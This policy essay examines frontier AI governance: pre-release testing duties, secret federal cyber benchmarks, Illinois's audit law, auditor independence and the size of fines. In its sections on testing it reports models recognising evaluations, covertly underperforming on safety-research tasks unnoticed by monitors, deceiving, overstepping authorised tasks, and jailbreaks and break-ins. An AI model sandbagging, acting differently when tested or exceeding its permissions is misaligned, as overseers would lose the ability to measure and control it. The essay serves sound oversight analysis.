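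Before training a model, the developer had to put protections against theft in place, be able to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests the developer would run and how it would act on the results, in enough detail for others to tell whether the developer had followed it. A senior employee would be responsible for the protocol, and the public would get a redacted copy.

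Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let an outsider repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

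The bill set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk. Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, asking how likely and how serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. This suits a fast-moving field, because a precaution unknown in 2024 might be ordinary care two years later. But no official would have approved a model before release, so the developer alone would have borne the uncertainty about whether a court would agree with its judgement.

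OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Californian members of Congress. In August 2024 its sponsor, Scott Wiener, weakened it. He dropped a proposed regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

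California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how and where people use a model and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on better evidence of how AI was developing.

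His point about size has held up well, given Jared Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. But it is an odd reason to prefer SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and doesn't ban releasing a model with unreasonable risk. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what the state gave up. The argument was about what OpenAI's framework meant, whereas SB 1047 would have made it about whether the model was too dangerous to release, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

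### The European duty to evaluate

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

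The Code sets stricter standards for the quality of tests than any American law. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, which may mean giving it tools, more computing power and several attempts. They must also check that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. The results should be reproducible, and testers need enough time, staff and access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. Developers should also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points during development and must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market.

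Signatories to the Code must also set their own limits beforehand for each risk, defined partly by measurable capabilities, and leave a margin for error. They may proceed only if the model stays within those limits. A company that sets lenient limits may still breach the Act's separate duty to reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office may test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. This testing power is the main difference between the European scheme and a Californian framework with the same wording. Enforcement began too recently to show how often the Commission will challenge a developer's limits.

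### Testing by agreement

The UK set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Neither institute can require developers to provide a model for testing. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers agreed in principle to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had yet to give the British institute pre-release access to their models. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the American institute test major new models before and after release.

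In the first joint test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They could report this to Anthropic privately, compare the result with those of other companies' models, and use expertise from agencies that study weapons, but they could not require Anthropic to act on the finding. This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep testers friendly and informed, but it also gives testers a reason not to offend the companies that grant them access.

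An institute that works by agreement also depends on its own government. The American institute, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems.

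In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, and outsiders have no good way to check whether this has happened while the reports remain unpublished.

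### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, prompted by concern about Mythos, moved the most important federal testing decision from the Commerce Department to the intelligence agencies. Under the order, several departments develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting others, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

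A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access. The partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get it.

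The order counts the 30 days from the release to partners, which comes before public release, and does not limit how long the public then waits. Many accounts, including *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release. The length was a compromise of sorts. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

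OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The departments had 60 days to design the framework, and an official confirmed in early August that they had finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

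By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without a statute or public criteria. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government refused that too on 30 October, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

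Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify the partners cleared to use a covered model early. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed. The first is dated one day before OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, though the index does not name the model. The government pointed only to a draft of the executive order for its legal authority, and it withheld that draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

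It makes sense to classify the test questions, because developers who saw them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them where American systems are weak. It is much harder to see why a developer's deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the way to challenge a decision should be secret. The government argued that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists, but that would justify hiding only the partners' names.

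Secrecy also leaves it unclear which models the framework covers. Allen describes it as applying to models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework may omit open-weight models, although the order itself contains no such exemption.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would preserve secrecy where it is needed, but the checks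 would take up some of the 30 days.

The order's more serious limitation is that its test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that habitually deceived its users, would not be covered on that basis. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form". The earlier dispute over whether it amounts to a licence concerns how much choice developers really have, but even a compulsory version would leave most catastrophic risks untested.

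### Why a good result may be wrong

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but proving that it lacks one is harder, because a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes time, computing power and skill, and criminals may later work at it more patiently than the testers did.

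Safeguard tests have the same weakness. A reported jailbreak led to the Commerce Department's restrictions of June 2026, which took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks. Any testing done before the release had not settled whether the safeguards would hold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK institute said it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported progress between two models released six months apart. The time its experts needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, so a one-hour test would have missed the second model's vulnerability.

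Models may also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the humans tested and 50 percent for guessing.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the UK institute replayed the scenario from its July 2026 incident with newer Claude models. These models attacked real targets less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test. Removing every clue that a scenario is artificial would help, but it is difficult, and a test that looks completely real is more dangerous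 if the model escapes it.

A model can also perform below its ability without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as improving AI capabilities, but about 10 percent on matched tasks presented as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed this. The tasks did not test dangerous abilities, and the model's ethical doubts seem to have contributed. But if a model can hold back unnoticed in one kind of work, a regulator should not assume that a low score on a weapons test reflects its full ability.

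Results often come late as well. The institutes published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 after both models were on sale, although the companies had received them earlier. This delay is acceptable if the developer acts on a warning, but customers choosing a model on launch day cannot use the findings. If a developer uses its model internally for months before releasing it, even testing before release is late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a duty to test must also include rules for keeping the model contained.

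A shortage of people who can check models underlies all this. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the American institute, calls the widening gap between what models can do and what anyone can check "verification asymmetry". He contrasts safety with mathematics, where AI systems produce proofs that others can verify independently. He wants public, standardised testing tools with benchmarks that people can interpret, which is nearly the opposite of classified testing. Public tests are easier to trust and correct, but models may have seen the questions in training. A government probably needs both public and classified tests, and enough staff to keep replacing the classified ones.

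### The release that OpenAI stopped

Despite these faults, tests sometimes change what a company does. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

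No American law required OpenAI to withhold the model. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and gave up a launch in a competitive market, which is strong evidence that a developer's own testing can be more than a formality. This is weaker evidence that voluntary testing is enough, because OpenAI had unusual reasons to avoid another failure two months after the Hugging Face break-in, with a lawsuit and a state investigation under way. A company under less scrutiny, or closer to running out of money, might have interpreted the same results differently.

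Most testing rules would not have forced the decision either. The federal cyber benchmark does not measure deception. An institute could have warned OpenAI but not stopped it. SB 1047 would have applied only if the deception created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The European Code comes closest because loss of control is one of the four risks it covers, but OpenAI would still have set its own limit.

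### Is a test without a pass mark worth requiring?

Under a duty to test without a pass mark, a developer could find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, record the result, and release the model the next day. Critics of weak testing rules argue that such a duty only produces information. They are right about the duty, but they undervalue the information. If a test shows that a model can find flaws in hospital software, a hospital with early access can repair them before the model is released. Allowing such repairs is the main purpose of the trusted partners in Executive Order 14409, and it does not depend on anyone's power to refuse a release. A written result also makes it hard for a company to claim later that it could not have known about a danger.

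If a law had set a pass mark requiring o1 to solve less than half of the 40 hacking challenges, the model would have passed with 45 percent, even though the margin of error ran up to about 60 percent. The law would also soon have needed harder challenges. The main problem with a fixed pass mark is that it rewards developers for testing badly. If a high score blocks release, a company gains by allowing the model fewer attempts, giving it worse tools or stopping the test early. If the score is used only for information, the company has less reason to keep it low, though publicity and the fear of lawsuits still give it some. A government that wants a binding pass mark therefore has to run the tests itself or closely control how others run them, and CAISSI cannot do that for every frontier model on $10 million a year.

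SB 1047 would have avoided writing a fixed test score into law by banning unreasonable risk and treating test scores as evidence. The Code of Practice has developers commit to a limit before they see the results, which at least makes it awkward to move the limit afterwards. Both approaches suit the current state of testing better than a single score in a statute, but they need someone outside the company who can judge whether the tests were any good, and an authority that can act when the developer's conclusion is wrong.

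## Independent audits

An independent audit checks whether a developer has done what the law or its own safety framework requires, whereas a test measures what a model can do. Suppose a developer's framework requires three biology tests before each release. Testers measure how much the model helps a novice. An auditor reads logs, emails and minutes to find out whether the company ran all three tests on the version it released, and whether the people who approved the release saw the results. An auditor may repeat a test to check a claim, but a company can still pass an audit with a dangerous model or fail one with a harmless model.

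*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Illinois, the first US state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers, gave auditors a narrower task.

### What Illinois will require

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Under the enacted text of SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers only the section with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and truthful statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section, so an auditor who finds an unreported incident need not mention it unless the company also departed from its framework.

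The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the findings.

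The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbidding copying and restricting note-taking.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section
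- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the method used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

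Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep its redactions even then. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy held by the state from public records law, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Usually, though, the official deciding whether to sue will see only the redacted copy that is available to the public.

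The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If an auditor spends three months examining a company's conduct in 2028, the public might not learn until the spring of 2029 that the company broke a promise in February 2028. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to a system. They recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, an extra review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of how the model behaves in use.

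Campaigners also wanted audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's SB 53 requires only that a company's framework describe how it uses outsiders to assess risk. The European Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, but they mainly test the model, while the AI Office checks whether the company has obeyed the rules. Signatories that cannot find qualified evaluators can go without them, but Illinois has no such exception.

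Illinois lets a developer follow a federal scheme instead of the state's rules only if that scheme also requires independent audits. The California and New York laws have no such condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### A lax framework and a clean report

The developer in the earlier example faithfully follows a lax framework, which treats a model as dangerous only if it can build and release a biological weapon without human help. An Illinois auditor would have to report substantial compliance. The law calls for recommendations only on improving compliance, so the auditor would have no duty to say that the threshold is far too high. The developer's more careful competitor, which skipped one of three promised tests, would get a report describing a material deviation.

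The audit could even make matters worse, because the lax company can show customers a clean report signed by an outsider. An account of the company's internal controls might still embarrass it, and an auditor could volunteer criticism of the framework. But a company that chooses its auditor can avoid one that tends to do so.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. A private auditor can answer the first by comparing the company's conduct with a published text. The second requires deciding how much risk the public should bear, and ARI would reserve that decision for the government. Illinois's audits cover only the first question, so they can catch broken promises and false statements but cannot raise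 a low standard.

### Auditors who depend on the fee

Suppose an audit firm earns $6 million a year, a third of it from one developer. If it reports a serious deviation, the developer can hire another auditor the next year, and the firm may have to lay off staff. Illinois's SB 315 forbids the developer to pay a bonus for a clean report, but it does not require the developer to rehire an auditor who wrote a critical one. Ordinary fees probably do not count as a forbidden financial interest, because the law expressly allows them. The law also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, require developers to change auditors, or bar auditors from selling them other services. The general auditing standards the law invokes may fill some of these gaps.

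The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

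1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of reports falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the difference came from their incentives and not from a few dishonest firms. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

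As written, Gujarat's old rules were stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. These safeguards did little because officials rarely checked the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues tested the four reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They also studied pollution, which a second team can measure again with the same instruments. A judgement about whether a company's safety staff had real authority is harder to repeat.

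**Financial auditing.** American public companies also choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. Inspectors found that the four biggest firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 26 percent of inspected audits in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, as Flook reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025. Inspectors also found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

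The sudden improvement at the biggest firms has drawn suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that a deficiency rate would normally fall more slowly as it neared zero, but here the fall sped up. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, replies to critics of the deficiency rates that a deficient audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, though a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds. Inspectors also choose risky audits, so the deficiency rates may overstate the problem across all audits. Illinois has no equivalent of the PCAOB, and without one nobody will be able to calculate such figures for AI audits.

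**Large online platforms.** The closest precedent for AI is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It too sets broad duties, such as assessing "systemic risks" to society, without saying exactly how to meet them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, examined the first 19 audit reports. Three accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) wrote 17 of them. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and avoided judging whether its efforts were adequate.

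FTI Consulting, which audited the social media company X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risk. X declined to follow its recommendations, citing an open investigation by the European Commission, and hired BDO the next year. BDO follows industry guidance that tells auditors to withhold judgement on matters the Commission is investigating, so its report contained no conclusion on them. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and Albert cannot prove that X switched to get a more lenient auditor. But only one other platform of the 19 switched that year, and the law allowed X to replace an auditor that had criticised it.

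KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) provides figures for both years, although KPMG is one of the auditors.

| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second year, these auditors gave 19 of 23 platforms and search engines a negative overall opinion, and 43 percent failed a specific duty to notify users promptly of decisions and explain how to appeal. Auditors were therefore much more willing to fail a company on a precise duty than on a vague one. Agreement among auditors can also be misleading. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about disclosing paid promotion by influencers and found that all eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested it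 with unequal care. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency reports.

An Illinois auditor will likewise find it easier to check a precise commitment, such as "we test every model for cyberattack skills before release", than a vague one, such as "we apply appropriate safeguards". Since developers write these commitments themselves, a company that wants to pass its audit easily has a reason to keep them vague.

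### Who could do the work

Nobody knows how many people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, because SB 315 creates no body to accredit them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in December 2025, mostly at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. Most of these people test models, and fewer have examined how a company makes decisions.

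Law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security could also enter the market. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. A partnership between the two could supply both skills, but to avoid checking its own work, it could not test a model before release and later audit whether the developer had tested it properly. Demand will come before 2028, because the six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

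The number of auditors needed depends on how deep an audit goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and give rough costs, which they call very uncertain:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What can still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's statements, with some testing | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
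| 2 | Mainly direct evidence gathered over months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Access to all the company's activities, monitored over years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Technical evidence that would expose even a determined cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

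The proposal recommends level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. Level 3 is currently very difficult and level 4 is not yet feasible. One of the few examples of a level 1 audit is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could sell audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

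SB 315 doesn't specify a level. Two developers could publish equally clean reports in 2029, one based on months of direct evidence and the other largely on interviews and company documents. Readers would have to check the method section to see the difference.

### Standards, secrets and cost

One objection to compulsory audits is that there is no agreed standard for them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage. The objection is largely correct about the science of safety, but a compliance audit needs less of that science than a rule setting a minimum level of safety would. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and accountants already have standards for gathering evidence and handling conflicts of interest. Evaluators have begun to develop the standards that are still missing. In December 2025,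 METR, the research institute RAND and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has issued a first standard for how developers and evaluators should work together.

Companies can also practise with a trial audit before the duty begins, as Levi and colleagues suggest, to learn which of their promises an outsider can check. Auditors learn much of what a standard should contain by doing audits, so waiting for complete standards would delay that learning. But audit experience alone is not enough, since the second round of European platform audits still suffered from vague duties that only a regulator could clarify.

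Audits pose a serious risk to developers' secrets. An auditor may see model weights, unreleased research or details of a weapons test, and one that works for several rivals could pass information between them. Other industries manage similar risks. When one company considers buying another, for instance, a separate team may study the target's secrets in a closed room without telling colleagues who could exploit them. Newer technical methods can let an outsider run tests without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such method, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

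The Illinois restrictions could still undermine the audit. If a developer forbids copying and limits notes, the auditor may be unable to document how it reached its conclusion, a fault that American inspectors look for in financial audits. A better rule would let the auditor keep full working papers in a secure room at the developer's offices, where an official could inspect them later.

Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue, and the leading companies a much smaller share. Staff time and delay could cost more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues add that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage to competitors that save money by skipping them, and that requiring audits of everyone removes this disadvantage. Regulators should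 worry more about very low prices than high ones. In Gujarat, plants could buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

### Government-approved verification organisations

Several proposals would replace auditors that a developer simply hires with independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that need government approval to conduct audits. ARI's plan is among the most detailed. The government would approve an organisation separately for each area of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would also inspect the organisation's work, as the PCAOB does, and could withdraw its approval.

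ARI thinks there is not yet a healthy market for such organisations and would introduce them in three phases. At first, government examiners would do all the checking, partly through permanent teams like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Once enough approved organisations existed in an area of risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, two organisations would examine the developer in each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still do some examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the private results.

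Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the organisations. ARI's plan would also cap the share of income an organisation can earn from one developer, require regular rotation and limit staff moves between examiners and developers. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review. Much of this resembles the Gujarat reforms: the fund corresponds to the central pool, and the organisation assigned by the government acts as a check on the one the developer picked. The plan also deals with the lax framework, because the government would set minimum standards and decide for itself whether each framework meets them.

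Staffing would be difficult in the first phase because the government would have to compete with developers and private auditors for the same few hundred specialists, and the federal testing institute has only a small budget. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough experts. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this would keep any single institution from holding too much power over AI. That argument is stronger now that the White House reviews models under an unpublished framework. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a way of paying auditors, but they suggest studying payment by insurers, who lose money when an auditor underestimates a risk.

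Approval could also lead lawmakers to shield a developer from lawsuits once an organisation has passed it. ARI rejects this and would let courts hold the developer liable despite a clean report. The organisations themselves could have limited protection from lawsuits while government examiners check the same things, which might encourage new organisations to form. They would lose that protection once the public relied mainly on their work, so a careless organisation could have to pay for harm it failed to prevent.

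## Penalties, liability and the power to stop a release

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety framework, but only regulators and courts can make the company pay for the breach or withdraw a model. A legal duty changes a company's behaviour more when someone is likely to discover a breach and the company would lose a lot as a result.

### What a fine costs a rich company

California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, not reporting a critical safety incident and departing from the company's own framework. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Frontier developers with less than $500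 million in revenue must also report incidents, but they do not risk this fine if they fail to do so. New York and Illinois will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3 percent figure, so it rises with the size of the company.

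For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Rules | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

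Suppose again that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $100 million to a company that cares only about money. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, and a state would have to prove 100 separate violations to cancel the gain. With a fine of $1.5 billion, a 7 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expected to pay a tenth of the $1.5 billion, the chance of being caught would have to be 67 percent.

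California's vetoed SB 1047 would have based fines on the cost of the computing used to train the model. Fines could have reached 10 percent of that cost for a first violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have been up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

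Small fines still have some effect. Most companies want to tell their customers that they obey the law, and a court ruling that a company broke it would help anyone else suing that company. But these effects depend on publicity, as voluntary promises do. A flat fine also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies it covers. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and less for a larger one.

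### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had three main powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, such as a model report or a summary of training data. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that may include the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

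EU law already lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model, while the US Congress is still debating such a power. The Commission does not need a court's approval first, although the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts afterwards. A recall would do little against an open-weight model.

The AI Act's article on fines for these developers sets a maximum of 3 percent of turnover for refusing to provide information or access, the same as for other breaches, and not the 1 percent that Christoph gives. If the fine for refusing were lower than the fine for the breach itself, a company with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.

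The office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it examines a model or orders any measures. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases. For example, a developer with weak tests for cyberattack skills might promise to bring in outside testers within a month. That would reduce the danger sooner than a fine that the company spends years contesting. But the promise must be precise enough for the Commission to notice a breach. Christoph expects other developers to notice if the first dialogues end in vague assurances.

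The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and send more requests for information to those that did not, such as Meta. This gives companies a practical reason to sign. However, the office is short of staff for this work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

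The office's powers were four months old in early December 2026, and the history of the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that major penalties will take longer. That law began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, within four months, but did not fine the company until December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for models would come near the end of 2028.

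The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents is an obvious early case for using the power to demand documents. The office can require OpenAI to hand over the internal records that would show whether it reported the incident "without undue delay".

### Why outsiders depend on whistleblowers

Regulators can punish only what they find out about. Irwin (2026) recounts in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet for weeks. Auditors and officials mostly see records the company has chosen to keep, but an employee may know about a test that nobody wrote down.

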